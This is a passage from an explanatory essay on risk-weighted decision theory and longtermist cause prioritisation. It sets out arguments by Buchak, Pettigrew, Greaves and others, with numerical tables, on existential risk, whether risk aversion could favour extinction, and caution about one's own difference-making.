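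Thoma and Weisberg (2017) base a criticism of the theory itself on this sensitivity. Its verdicts can change when outcomes are described more finely, so it should include every possibility that matters to the person choosing. But someone guaranteed $1 million still faces life's other risks, and once these are included, the theory has trouble explaining the Allais choices. Buchak offered two replies, and *No escape from Allais* (Thoma and Weisberg 2019) argues that both have technical and philosophical problems. For the long-run future, the criticism implies that Flourishing can't go into the formula as a single number unless all surviving futures are about equally good.

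*How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak 2023) compares three kinds of programme with the same expected benefit. "Existential insurance" makes a terrible event less likely, a "steady increase" slightly improves the ordinary outcome, and an "existential lottery" makes a wonderful event more likely. Cautious people prefer the insurance to the steady increase, and the steady increase to the lottery. Suppose the terrible event is worth −100, the ordinary outcome 0 and the wonderful event 100, and each extreme has a 5% chance. If each programme adds 1 to the expected value, then with r(p) = p² the insurance adds 1.91 to the score, the steady increase 1.00 and the lottery 0.11. Here, averting catastrophe counts about twice as much as a modest improvement in ordinary futures with the same expected benefit, and about 17 times as much as a better chance of a rare, excellent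 future.

Someone who dislikes unclear odds may instead prefer the steady increase if nobody knows whether the insurance lowers the risk by 0 or 2 percentage points. Buchak models this attitude by giving extra weight to the lowest expected value that the evidence allows. A person who gives three quarters of the weight to the lowest estimate and is otherwise neutral about risk would value the insurance at half as much as the steady increase. This would matter for AI only if the effects of work to avert catastrophe were less certain than those of work to improve the quality of the future, but the effects of work on quality seem at least as hard to estimate.

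All these figures assume that extinction is the worst possible outcome. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that risk aversion can even favour extinction if a dystopia worse than extinction is also possible.

### Is it rational to reject independence?

A project that has the same effects in a nearly doomed world and a safe one shows what rejecting independence involves. The project raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point, but it also gives a 10% chance that the future is worth 0.20 instead of 0.10. In the nearly doomed world, it replaces an 11% chance of a future worth 0.10 with a 10% chance of one worth 0.20. In the safe world, it replaces a certain future worth 0.10 with a 1% chance of extinction, an 89% chance of a future worth 0.10 and a 10% chance of one worth 0.20.

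The project raises expected value by 0.009 in both worlds. But someone who uses r(p) = p² would accept it in the doomed world, where it raises the score from 0.0012 to 0.0020, and reject it in the safe world, where it lowers the score from 0.1000 to 0.0990. Defenders of independence find this inconsistent because, as in the asteroid example, the worlds differ only in cases the project doesn't change.

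Buchak would reply that the project destroys a guarantee only in the safe world, since the doomed world had none to lose. In her view, the values and probabilities don't settle how far to risk a worse result for the chance of a better one, so people have to decide that themselves. Expected utility theory assumes a single correct answer, which is to go by the average. Her reply shows that the independence axiom needs an argument, but it won't persuade someone who finds the axiom obvious.

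One could try to keep the axiom by redescribing the outcomes, so that extinction counts as worse if humanity gave up guaranteed survival. Pettigrew earlier proposed a general method for this. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak objects that the new values make little sense. In one example, the value of a gamble's worst outcome rises from 3 to 5.1 and the value of its best falls from 6 to 2.4, although the person would still prefer getting the best outcome for certain to getting the worst for certain.

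### Decisions in stages

A different objection comes from decisions made in stages. Suppose planners in the safe world could get a forecast of whether they are in the 11% of cases where the project makes a difference. If they are, the project offers a 10/11 chance of a future worth 0.20 and a 1/11 chance of extinction. With r(p) = p², that scores about 0.165, which is more than a guaranteed 0.10. Planners who reject the project today would therefore accept it after hearing that it makes a difference, and they would have no reason to reject it after hearing that it doesn't.

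They can foresee this, so they have a reason to refuse the forecast, even if it came with a small benefit in every possible future. By refusing, they end up with a future worth 0.10 and no benefit. They would certainly have done better to accept the forecast and the benefit, then reject the project anyway. The philosopher Rachael Briggs uses a case like this to argue that the theory leads people to choose plans that are worse by their own standards.

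Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose a worse plan when a better one is available. One of her answers is that people can make a plan and stick to it, which would get them both the benefit and the safe future. Her other answer is that if people can't bind their later selves, the better plan isn't available to them, just as one person can't choose an outcome that requires someone else's cooperation. The result is unfortunate, but nobody has chosen irrationally. Defenders of the theory must accept one of these answers. For AI policy, sticking to a plan may be hard, because the government that makes it is often not the one that has to keep to it.

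Pettigrew also objects on grounds of accuracy. Someone who uses r(p) = p² scores a coin flip between 0 and 100 at 25. If she scores a bet on heads and a bet on tails this way, her squared errors relative to the actual payoffs add up to 6,250 however the coin lands. Scoring both bets at 50 reduces the total to 5,000. Buchak answers that the scores are meant to rank options, not to predict how they will turn out, but she accepts that this is a drawback of her theory. The estimate of how much more value the world would gain by solving non-Flourishing is therefore still 36 to 1. The ratio of 16 to 1 measures how much more a cautious person should care about solving it.

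## Can a risk-averse theory favour extinction over survival?

A risk-averse theory can favour extinction over survival if the future might turn out much worse than extinction. Pettigrew describes a model in which a moderately cautious person who cares about total happiness should prefer raising the risk of extinction to lowering it. He offers the argument as a challenge to people who give priority to the long-run future, not as a recommendation, and admits he doesn't know what to conclude from it. The result depends heavily on how good a middling future would be, and even people who accept it have much better ways to avoid a terrible future than extinction.

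### Four futures and two charities

The model measures value in years of human life lived with extraordinary pleasure. Suffering counts as negative, and the worst possible life is as bad as the best is good. Pettigrew gives the four futures these values and probabilities.

| Future | What happens | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | 10 billion people at a time live wonderful lives for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
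| Mediocre | Humanity survives for a long time with very mixed lives, or for less time with happier ones | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinct | Humanity dies out within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long miserable | 10 billion people at a time suffer almost constantly for a billion years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can keep her money, which leaves these probabilities unchanged. She can give it to the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. Or she can give it to the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity and raises that risk by the same amount. When the risk of extinction falls, the other three futures become more likely in proportion to their current probabilities, so the long happy future gains 100 times as much probability as the long miserable one.

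The Happy Future Fund therefore raises expected value by about a billion units, and the Quiet End Foundation lowers it by about the same amount. For comparison, Pettigrew estimates that saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years of life, at a lower level of happiness.

### Where the ranking flips

Now suppose the donor uses Buchak's risk-weighted theory with the risk function r(p) = p^k, where a higher k means more caution and k = 1 gives expected value. Let L be the probability of the long happy future and M the probability of the long miserable one. For small changes like these, lowering the risk of extinction raises the score only if:

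L^k + 10⁻⁸ × 0.99^k > M

The 10⁻⁸ is the mediocre future's value as a fraction of the long happy future's value, and 0.99 is the probability of a future at least as good as the mediocre one.

Caution greatly shrinks the first term, because the long happy future is an unlikely improvement at the top of the ranking. At k = 1.5, its probability of 1 in 100,000 counts as only 1 in 32 million. But misery is at the bottom of the ranking, so its probability of 1 in 10 million doesn't shrink, and it has about three times the weight of the long happy future.

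If we ignore the mediocre future, the ranking flips when 10^(−5k) equals 10⁻⁷, which gives k = 1.4. Including that future raises the threshold to 1.41. This is fairly mild caution. Someone at the threshold would trade a coin flip between 100 units and nothing for a guaranteed 38 units, compared with 25 under r(p) = p².

Pettigrew states his result for exponents above 1.5, but the threshold is somewhat lower. At exactly 1.5, the Happy Future Fund already lowers the score by about 9 million units, and the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount.

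The threshold moves a lot with the odds of misery. The table keeps the probability of the long happy future at 1 in 100,000.

| Probability of misery | Exponent at which the ranking flips | Sure amount worth a coin flip between 100 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Just above 1 | Just under 50 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.20 | 44 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.41 | 38 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.94 | 26 |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 229 | Practically 0 |

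In the first row, happiness and misery are equally likely and almost cancel out, so the slightest caution favours extinction. In the last row, no realistic amount of caution favours extinction, because the mediocre future is enough to justify survival by itself. That future is 99% likely, so caution hardly reduces its weight.

With an exponent of 1.5 or more, Pettigrew's result holds whatever the starting risk of extinction, including the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 6. It also holds whether the donation changes that risk by 1 in 10 million or by 1 in 100.

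The result is less secure if a happy future contains goods with no counterpart in a miserable one, such as great art and science. At an exponent of 1.5, making the long happy future three times as valuable would reverse the ranking, but at 1.6 even eight times wouldn't be enough. The ranking can also change if the donation improves the odds of a good future if humanity survives. Suppose either charity would also double the chance of the long happy future and cut the chance of misery to a fifth of what it was. Someone with an exponent of 1.7 would then be roughly indifferent between the two charities. With an exponent of 2, she would favour extinction even if the chance of misery fell to a ninth of what it was.

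### How good is a middling future?

The model's weakest point is the value it assigns to the mediocre future. That value, 10¹¹, equals ten years of wonderful life for 10 billion people. Spread over a billion years, it makes an average year of life worth one hundred-millionth of a wonderful one, so this future is barely better than nothing. The long happy future contributes about a thousand times as much expected value, although its probability is only 1 in 100,000. Survival in this model is therefore close to a gamble on a very unlikely outcome, which is the kind of gamble a cautious person likes least.

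Raising the value of the mediocre future to 10¹² moves the threshold from 1.41 to about 1.75. At 10¹³, equivalent to a thousand years of wonderful life for 10 billion people, the threshold rises to about 229. So if humanity's ordinary prospects are even modestly good, a 1 in 10 million chance of misery won't make a cautious person favour extinction.

The running example has much better ordinary prospects than Pettigrew's model. Suppose Surviving is 0.80, a dystopia is as bad as the best feasible future is good, and every other surviving future is worth 0.10. By expected value, lowering the risk of extinction stops being worthwhile once the chance of dystopia exceeds 7.3%. With the risk function r(p) = p², the threshold is 5.8%, so risk aversion changes the verdict only when the chance of dystopia is between 5.8% and 7.3%. In Pettigrew's model, the same risk function changes the verdict for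 any chance of misery between about 1 in 100 million and 1 in 100,000.

### Which catastrophe is worst?

Even so, if a dystopia worse than extinction is possible, risk aversion can reduce the weight given to preventing extinction. A risk-averse theory gives the most weight to preventing the dystopia, and some of the futures that survival makes possible are dystopias. The earlier relative weight of 2 for averting catastrophe assumed that nothing could be worse than extinction.

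The next table shows this for the running example, again with r(p) = p² and a dystopia worth −1. Each weight is how much a unit of expected gain from the project counts relative to a unit gained by slightly improving all the ordinary surviving futures. Averting extinction makes ordinary futures and dystopias more likely in proportion to their current probabilities.

| Chance of dystopia | Weight of averting extinction | Weight of preventing dystopia |
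|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | – |
| 1% | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 3% | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 6% | Below 0 | 2.5 |

A small chance of dystopia makes little difference to the weight of averting extinction. But if the chance is 5%, a cautious person would prefer a slight improvement in ordinary futures to an equal expected gain from averting extinction. At 6%, she would consider averting extinction a loss, even though it still raises expected value.

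A cautious person would therefore give more weight to preventing an AI takeover that fills the universe with suffering than to preventing one that kills everyone and creates nothing. Preventing a dystopia counts as improving Flourishing, so caution can add weight to Flourishing too.

### Working on dystopia directly

Someone who gives priority to avoiding misery still has little reason to support extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, point out that she could work on the causes of misery instead, such as permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. Whatever one's attitude to risk, shifting a given amount of probability from misery to a middling or happy future is better than shifting it to extinction.

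Pettigrew's own numbers make this reply very strong. Raising the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 lowers the chance of the long miserable future by only about 1 in a trillion, because misery was so unlikely to begin with. A project that shifted the same amount of probability from misery to the mediocre future would do better than the Quiet End Foundation, and it would need to remove only about 0.001% of the existing risk of misery.

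One could reply that threats of misery are hard to eliminate and might return over a billion years, whereas extinction removes them for good. But Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully. The founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which asks people to stop having children, concedes that his plan would need everyone to comply. More realistic routes to extinction include war, climate catastrophe and rushed AI development, all of which could leave survivors in a worse world. For example, AI might disempower humanity without killing everyone. In the model, a side effect that raised the chance of misery by 1 in a trillion would cancel the whole reduction that extinction offers.

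These replies still support putting resources into preventing the worst futures, such as dystopia, but they remove the case for hastening extinction unless nobody can make any direct progress on preventing those futures.

### Whose caution should count?

So far the argument applies only to people who are cautious themselves. Pettigrew also argues that everyone should reach the same conclusion, because choices about the long-run future affect other people, most of whom are probably risk-averse. In his example, a climber roped to seven others she is leading must decide whether to continue up a dangerous slope. She can't ask the group, but she knows that all eight have the same desire to reach the summit and the same fear of injury, and that three of them would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back.

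Pettigrew finds Buchak's Risk Principle too strict, because it would forbid a risk if there were even a one-in-a-million chance that the person affected would reject it. He proposes combining the attitudes of everyone affected and giving more weight to the cautious, which would let a government build nuclear power stations despite some people's reasonable fears. His rule covers only choices that could cause harm, so someone could still choose a holiday that might be either good or wonderful over one that is sure to be very good.

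Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue instead that the leader in the climbing case should turn back because going on would expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky operation that is beneficial on average if the patient agrees to it, even without knowing the patient's attitude to risk. Pettigrew's rule seems to forbid the operation because the patient might be cautious.

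They also question why other people's attitudes to risk should matter at all. In Buchak's theory, an attitude to risk is a judgment about how to pursue one's goals, and a person's judgment about that may have little bearing on what is good for them. If we assume instead that people's attitudes reflect their interests, a conflict arises. Suppose Ann and Bob both have the usual Allais preferences, and a planner must choose between two policies.

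| | 1% chance | Another 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A: Ann | Small benefit | Small benefit | Small benefit |
| Policy A: Bob | Large benefit | Nothing | Nothing |
| Policy B: Ann | Large benefit | Nothing | Small benefit |
| Policy B: Bob | Small benefit | Small benefit | Nothing |

Ann prefers A because it guarantees her a small benefit. Neither policy guarantees Bob anything, and he prefers A because a 1% chance of a large benefit seems better to him than a 2% chance of a small one. But in every column the two policies provide the same benefits and differ only in who gets which. An impartial planner who cares only about outcomes has no reason to prefer either.

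In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) uses a case with the same structure to argue against Pettigrew. If the point is to respect Ann and Bob's attitudes to risk, the planner should choose A, which both want. But Pettigrew's rule applies their shared caution to the total benefit, which is the same either way, so the rule would allow B.

Pettigrew's *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) replies to a draft of this objection. Utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total welfare, know which outcomes are best, but their theory doesn't settle which attitude to risk to use when they are uncertain. He thinks they must justify the attitude they pick to the people affected, but not each choice that follows from it. He compares this with picking probabilities when reasonable people disagree about how likely something is. The people affected may still dislike the choice,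 but each is considering only their own welfare, while the utilitarian is considering everyone's.

Mogensen answers that the planner who chose B would have nothing persuasive to tell Ann and Bob. Policies A and B have the same score under any risk function, so pointing to the risk function Ann and Bob share doesn't show any concern for what they want. He also thinks a duty to defer to other people's attitudes to risk must come from respect for persons, not from the aim of producing the best outcomes. That would make it an odd premise in an argument addressed to people who care only about outcomes. Mogensen's argument is stronger, because Pettigrew's reply explains why utilitarians need some attitude to risk but not why they should adopt other people's.

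### People who might never exist

Deferring to other people is even harder when our choice determines who they will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone deciding when to have a child. A child born in her turbulent twenties would be equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. A different child, born in her thirties, would certainly have a satisfied life but would grow up loving risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have had the other, so she does wrong either way.

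Judging each option instead by the attitudes to risk of the people it would create could favour an option whose every outcome is slightly worse. Suppose a parent could raise a child in a suburb, where the child would grow up cautious, or in a slightly less pleasant city centre, where the child would grow up bold. The child's chances of a happy or unhappy life are otherwise the same. This rule could favour the city because a bold person would rate those chances more highly than a cautious one.

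Pettigrew tries to avoid such puzzles by claiming only that we should reject a risk if every population that might exist would have us reject it. In his model, a population would reject the risk only if its combined attitude to risk had an exponent above 1.41. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think it unlikely that every possible population would be cautious, and nobody has good evidence about the risk attitudes of people a million years from now.

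Mogensen raises a more basic problem. He thinks respecting people's attitudes means scoring the risks each person faces and combining those scores. But a person who exists in only some outcomes has no level of welfare in the others, so she has no score. Counting nonexistence as zero welfare would give her one, but Mogensen finds that as incredible as giving logic a temperature. Counting only people who are certain to exist would also avoid the problem, but it would leave out nearly everyone in the long-run future.

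Another possible rule scores each population that might exist as if it were certain to exist, then applies the risk function to those scores. Mogensen gives a counterexample with three equally likely outcomes and r(p) = p². In one outcome, we could add a person whose life would be worth living without affecting anyone else. Doing so lowers the score from 6.67 to 4.56, because two of the outcomes then contain exactly the same people. The rule treats those people as facing a gamble between the two outcomes and discounts their welfare for risk, then discounts the population's score for risk again.

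Mogensen concludes that no known principle both respects people's attitudes and gives acceptable results when the population can vary. This is a serious problem for the claim that everyone must be cautious on behalf of future people. The problem doesn't affect someone who is cautious about the total value of the future for her own reasons, because every outcome has a total value, whoever exists in it.

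### Does the result refute the theory?

Some will think the argument refutes risk-weighted theory. Part of the theory's appeal is that it fits the choices ordinary cautious people make, as in the Allais cases. Yet hardly any of those people would want to end humanity to avoid a 1 in 10 million chance of misery, especially if a wonderful future were 100 times as likely.

But the verdict follows from the theory only when combined with Pettigrew's assumptions about value, and people who reject the verdict may be rejecting those assumptions rather than the theory. Many think that humanity's survival is good in itself, apart from the happiness it brings. Pettigrew doubts this, because he thinks humanity's existence matters for the valuable things people can do, such as making art and caring for one another, and people never do these things in the long miserable future. Expected value would also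 favour extinction in his model if the long miserable future were slightly more likely than the long happy one, so a theory can't be wrong merely because it sometimes favours extinction. The verdict also reverses if the mediocre future is better, so the model gives only weak evidence against the theory.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a case that is more troubling for the theory. There is a 70% chance that civilisations on Earth and a nearby planet will both become utopias, and a 30% chance that both will become dystopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. With r(p) = p², the gamble on a single planet scores −2, so humanity would rather die out than take it. It could die out now, or first wait to see whether it can reach the other planet and prevent civilisation there too. There is a 50% chance that it can.

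Dying out now scores −2, while waiting scores −15.5. Yet waiting seems sensible, since it gives humanity a 50% chance of stopping a gamble that is not worth taking by the theory's own standard. If humanity waits, the chance of a dystopia on the other planet falls from 30% to 15%, and the chance of a utopia falls from 70% to 35%. With this risk function, halving the chance of a utopia lowers the score by more than halving the chance of a dystopia raises it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this result is a good enough reason to abandon the theory. Someone whose main aim was to prevent suffering would wait, because waiting halves the chance of a dystopia.

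## Does it matter whether the caution concerns the world or one's own contribution?

In the running example, caution about how good the world will be gives averting catastrophe a relative weight of about 2. Caution about how much good one's own work does can cut that weight to about 1/80. In the conference talk *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck (2024) explains that some people mainly want to avoid the worst outcomes for the world, while others mainly want to avoid spending money that achieves nothing or does harm. Philosophers call the second attitude difference-making risk aversion.

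One scores an action this way by comparing the world if one acts with the world if one does nothing, and applying the caution to the difference. How good or bad the world already is does not affect the score.

### Splitting a gift

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) imagine a donor, Mustafa, who has $1,000 for charity. He could fund mosquito nets or treatment for parasitic worms. He thinks that each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run and that nets are slightly better on average. If the two charities succeed or fail independently, giving to both raises his chance of helping from 50% to 75%.

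Suppose $1,000 would do 10 units of good if nets work, and 9 units if worm treatment works. Giving everything to nets has an expected value of 5, and splitting the money has an expected value of 4.75. But if Mustafa applies the risk function r(p) = p² to the good he does, giving everything to nets scores 2.5 and splitting scores 2.94.

A donor who is cautious about the world may also want to split her gift. Buchak shows that she should in simple cases like this one, as long as nothing else is uncertain. In practice much else is uncertain, and the cautious choice can then be to give everything to one charity. For example, one charity might help most in the circumstances that are already worst, as insurance does. Or other donors might have given far more to nets, in which case funding only worm treatment would spread the total donations more evenly.

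In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, Snowden (2019) argues that people may be risk-averse about their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when choosing for others. On his view, donors shouldn't be cautious, and in simple cases they should give to only one charity. Buchak takes the opposite view, that we should be more cautious when choosing for others.

### Backing a long shot

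The two kinds of caution differ much more sharply over long shots. Suppose a $10,000 donation has a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill 10 billion people. This assumes that $1 billion would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the top of the range Clatterbuck reports from surveys of researchers. The expected gain is 100 lives. Suppose the same donation to a malaria charity would have a 50% chance of saving two lives, for an expected gain of one life.

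With r(p) = p², a donor who is cautious about her own difference scores the long shot at a millionth of a life and the malaria gift at half a life. She would fund the long shot only if the catastrophe threatened more than 5 quadrillion lives. If she looked only at her chance of helping, no stakes would be high enough. (She could reach a similar verdict by rounding tiny probabilities down to zero, or by putting a ceiling on the value of the difference humanity makes.)

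Suppose she applies the same risk function to the state of the world. If the probability of survival is 0.80, the donation raises it to 0.80000001. This adds about 160 lives to her score, which is more than the expected gain of 100, while the malaria gift adds at most two. Greaves and colleagues think many donors miss this distinction. People who prefer global health to preventing extinction often say they are risk-averse, but their reasoning works only if the risk they want to avoid is making no difference.

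### Choosing a worse prospect

Greaves and colleagues argue that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence, which they define as preferring whatever is better. Their argument uses stochastic dominance. One prospect stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. A benevolent person should prefer the dominant prospect, however cautious she is.

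In their example, a coin flip and a donor's choice together determine how good the world is. The table uses 30 for one amount that they leave open.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 30 |

Both A and B guarantee a world worth at least 10 and give a 50% chance of one worth at least 20, but only B gives any chance of 30, so B stochastically dominates A. However, A adds 10 whichever way the coin lands, while B adds nothing on heads and 30 on tails. With r(p) = p², a donor who is cautious about the difference she makes scores A at 10 and B at 7.5, so she chooses A. If she applied the same caution to the total value of the world instead, she would score A at 12.5 and B at 15, and choose B.

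She is wrong because she ignores how good the world would be without her. B achieves nothing on heads, when the world is already fairly good, but does a lot of good on tails, when the world would otherwise be at its worst.

Wanting to make a difference leads to bad choices only when it is combined with caution. Greaves and colleagues describe a rescuer, Jon, who hears of a landslide. If it is severe, he can save six people and 14 will die. If it is mild, he can save two and one will die. Jon hopes it is severe so that he can save more people. That hope is hardly benevolent, but he will help either way. Someone who maximises the expected difference she makes chooses the same actions as someone who maximises the expected value of the world.

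### When everyone plays safe

Difference-making caution can also make a group do worse than it could have done for certain. In another example from Greaves and colleagues, Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe or a risky way of saving lives. The safe way saves two lives but causes harm as bad as, say, losing half a life. The risky way saves either four lives or none, with equal probability, and if both choose it, exactly one will succeed.

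With r(p) = p², each man scores the safe way at 1.5 and the risky way at 1, so both choose the safe way and together do 3 lives' worth of good. If both had taken the risk, they would certainly have saved four people.

Benevolent people can also end up with a worse result than necessary for other reasons, such as misjudging what others will do. But Rio and Renzo agree about the odds and have the same values, so Greaves and colleagues attribute the worse result to their preferences. This argument is weaker than the one from stochastic dominance. The paper acknowledges that people who are cautious about the world can have the same problem if some are more cautious than others. Rio and Renzo could also avoid the problem by caring about the difference they make together. But it is hard to justify limiting the group to two people, and as it grows, their concern gets closer to ordinary concern for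 the world.

### Unclear probabilities

Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of gambles whose probabilities are unclear. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, whichever colour wins. This attitude seems to count against work on existential risk, because estimates of how much a project lowers the risk of extinction are often guesswork, whereas researchers can measure the effects of mosquito nets in trials.

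Greaves and colleagues reply that this argument also depends on looking only at one's own effect. Humanity's chance of survival is already very unclear, and they see no particular reason to think that work to lower the risk makes that chance less clear.

They also show that caution about unclear odds can make a group do worse. Suppose one person wins if a black ball comes up and another wins if a red ball comes up. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the unknown urn does as much good as saving 10.5. If both bet on the unknown urn, exactly one of them wins, so the total is certain to be 10.5. But each may prefer the known urn because her own odds are clearer there, and if both choose it, the total is only 10. Ambiguity aversion about one's own difference, unlike difference-making risk aversion, need not lead anyone to choose a stochastically dominated option.

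Buchak points out that unclear odds can be a reason to split donations. Suppose two medical charities rely on rival theories of a disease. One charity has a 25% chance of success and the other 75%, but nobody knows which is which. A donor who gives to only one faces unclear odds, while an equal split has the same expected value whichever theory is right.

### Can anyone defend difference-making caution?

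One defence of caution about one's own contribution is that people want their lives to be meaningful. Someone who saves hundreds of children has done something significant, whereas someone who gives up a comfortable life to prevent a catastrophe that was never going to happen may feel she did so for nothing. Greaves and colleagues find this understandable and don't claim that benevolence is all that matters morally. But they doubt that this defence helps donors who hoped to find meaning in being benevolent, because those donors would be letting the world become worse for the sake of a benevolent life.

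The desire for a meaningful life also can't explain why people object to other people's long shots. If a foundation moved millions of dollars from malnourished children to insects with a 1% chance of being sentient, many would complain that the money will almost certainly do nothing, even though the foundation's choice doesn't make their own lives less meaningful. They may think that actual improvements matter more than chances of improvement, but that would still leave the coin example unexplained.

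A more practical defence of difference-making caution is that we know much more about our own effects than about the total value of the world. People who ultimately care about the world could therefore use such caution as a rule of thumb. But it would be a poor rule whenever a project helps most in the worlds in most trouble, as work on preventing a catastrophe does. Clatterbuck found difference-making caution plausible for a while but has become less inclined towards it.

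Michael St. Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, is sympathetic to the attitude but objects that the standard version favours doing nothing. Suppose acting and not acting each have a 50% chance of causing a tornado through some unforeseeable chain of events, but in different circumstances. The two prospects are equally good, yet a cautious person gives more weight to the tornado she might cause than to the one she might prevent. With r(p) = p², she won't take an even chance of helping or harming unless the benefit is more than three times the harm. Nearly every action has unforeseeable effects, so she may do nothing at all. If she treats her existing plans as the default, she will also be too reluctant to change them.

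St. Jules suggests several repairs:

- Give less than proportional weight to large harms as well as large benefits. The two tornadoes then cancel out, and long shots still look unattractive.
- Compare the worst outcome of acting with the worst outcome of doing nothing, the next worst with the next worst, and so on. In the coin example, A then adds 10 and 10 while B adds 10 and 20, so B wins. However, these gaps are no longer the differences the donor would actually make, because the paired outcomes can happen in different circumstances.
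- Treat every option in turn as the default, so that doing nothing has no special status. Whether one option beats another can then depend on which other options are available.

The last repair can even favour long shots. Suppose the choice is between saving one life for certain and a 1 in a million chance of saving a million. If the long shot is the default, choosing the sure life carries a tiny risk of saving 999,999 fewer lives than the default would have. St. Jules models caution as diminishing returns to the difference one makes, so that possible loss counts heavily enough to make the long shot preferable. With the risk function r(p) = p², the two options would tie.

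### Modelling different causes

In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), Laura Duffy tested how much these attitudes matter for real choices. She estimated the value of spending $1,000 on nine projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk, measured in years of healthy human life or the equivalent for animals.

The four existential-risk projects were not specific to AI. Two were "conservative" and two were "risky", with larger expected effects but a lower chance of having any effect and a higher chance of backfiring. Duffy assumed that in each pair, one project's effects would last 100 to 1,000 years and the other's 10,000 to 100,000 years.

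The animal estimates depend on how likely animals are to be sentient and how intensely they can feel. Duffy put the probability of sentience at about 90% for hens and 40% for shrimp. She assumed that, if they are sentient, their experiences are on average 0.29 times as intense as a human's for hens and 0.44 times for shrimp, with very wide uncertainty.

For caution about the world, she used Buchak's theory with eight possible states, one for each combination of whether hens suffer greatly, whether shrimp do, and whether an existential catastrophe occurs. She modelled caution about one's own difference in two main ways. In one, existential-risk work makes a difference only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. In the other, lowering the probability of catastrophe counts as a difference in itself, but the most pessimistic estimates of that effect get extra weight.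 The table shows approximate results for seven projects. The units vary between models, so the numbers are best compared within a column.

| | Expected value | Caution about the world | Caution about the world and unclear odds | Caution about preventing a catastrophe | Caution about lowering the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk: risky, long-lasting | 100,000 | 20,000 | −16,000 | −200,000 | −130,000 |
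| Existential risk: conservative, long-lasting | 40,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | −6,000 | 25,000 |
| Existential risk: risky, shorter | 1,600 | 200 | −160 | −2,000 | −1,300 |
| Existential risk: conservative, shorter | 600 | 80 | 40 | −60 | 300 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 1,300 | 1,300 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Better water for farmed shrimp | 1,600 | 500 | 80 | 130 | 60 |
| Mosquito nets | 20 | 20 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

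These figures include revisions from November 2023. Most results barely changed, but the conservative existential-risk projects became less attractive under weighted linear utility. This model represents caution about one's own contribution by giving outcomes extra weight in proportion to how bad they are. The long-lasting project fell from between −100 and −1,000 to about −6,000, and the shorter one fell from near zero to about −40.

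Under caution about the world, long-lasting existential-risk work still ranked highest, but its lead shrank. The risky version of this work was about 80 times as good as cage-free campaigns by expected value, but only 16 times as good under caution. Rethink Priorities attributes how well the campaigns did to how much hens probably suffer already. So caution about the world doesn't always help existential-risk work relative to other causes, because it also gives weight to other terrible things.

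For a donor who is cautious about whether their contribution will prevent a catastrophe, all four existential-risk projects were worse than doing nothing. This holds even for a mildly cautious donor, who would give up saving 10 people for certain only for at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000, though a 1% chance would have the same expected value. This attitude corresponds to a risk function with an exponent of about 1.3. Mosquito nets still did some good under this model, but cage-free campaigns did about 40 times as much.

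The conservative projects do well again if lowering a risk counts as making a difference. A donor therefore has to decide whether she achieves anything by reducing the risk of a catastrophe that would not have happened anyway. I would say she does, just as a person achieves something by wearing a seat belt on a drive without a crash.

Many of the inputs are guesses, and the model leaves out diminishing returns, side effects and future risks of astronomical suffering, so it is better evidence of how attitudes to risk change a ranking than of which project is best. According to *How Rethink Priorities is Addressing Risk and Uncertainty*, Rethink Priorities planned to keep calculating expected value and to use risk-averse theories to find options that look good under many approaches.

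### Long shots in work on AI

The table uses the running example to show how the two kinds of caution affect work on AI. It compares three projects that each have an expected gain of 0.001, assuming every surviving future would otherwise be worth 0.10. Both scores use r(p) = p².

| Project | Chance of making a difference | Gain if it does | Score for the world | Score for one's own difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
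| Averting catastrophe | 1% | 0.10 | 0.0016 | 0.00001 |
| Slightly improving every surviving future | 80% | 0.00125 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| Making the best feasible future more likely | 0.11% | 0.90 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

With this risk function, an action's score for someone who is cautious about their own contribution is its expected gain multiplied by its chance of making a difference. This kind of caution favours actions that are likely to succeed, whether they improve the chance of survival or the quality of the future. Averting catastrophe scores only 1/80 as much as slightly improving every surviving future, but about nine times as much as making the best feasible future more likely. For someone who is cautious about the world instead, averting catastrophe scores twice as much as slightly improving every surviving future.

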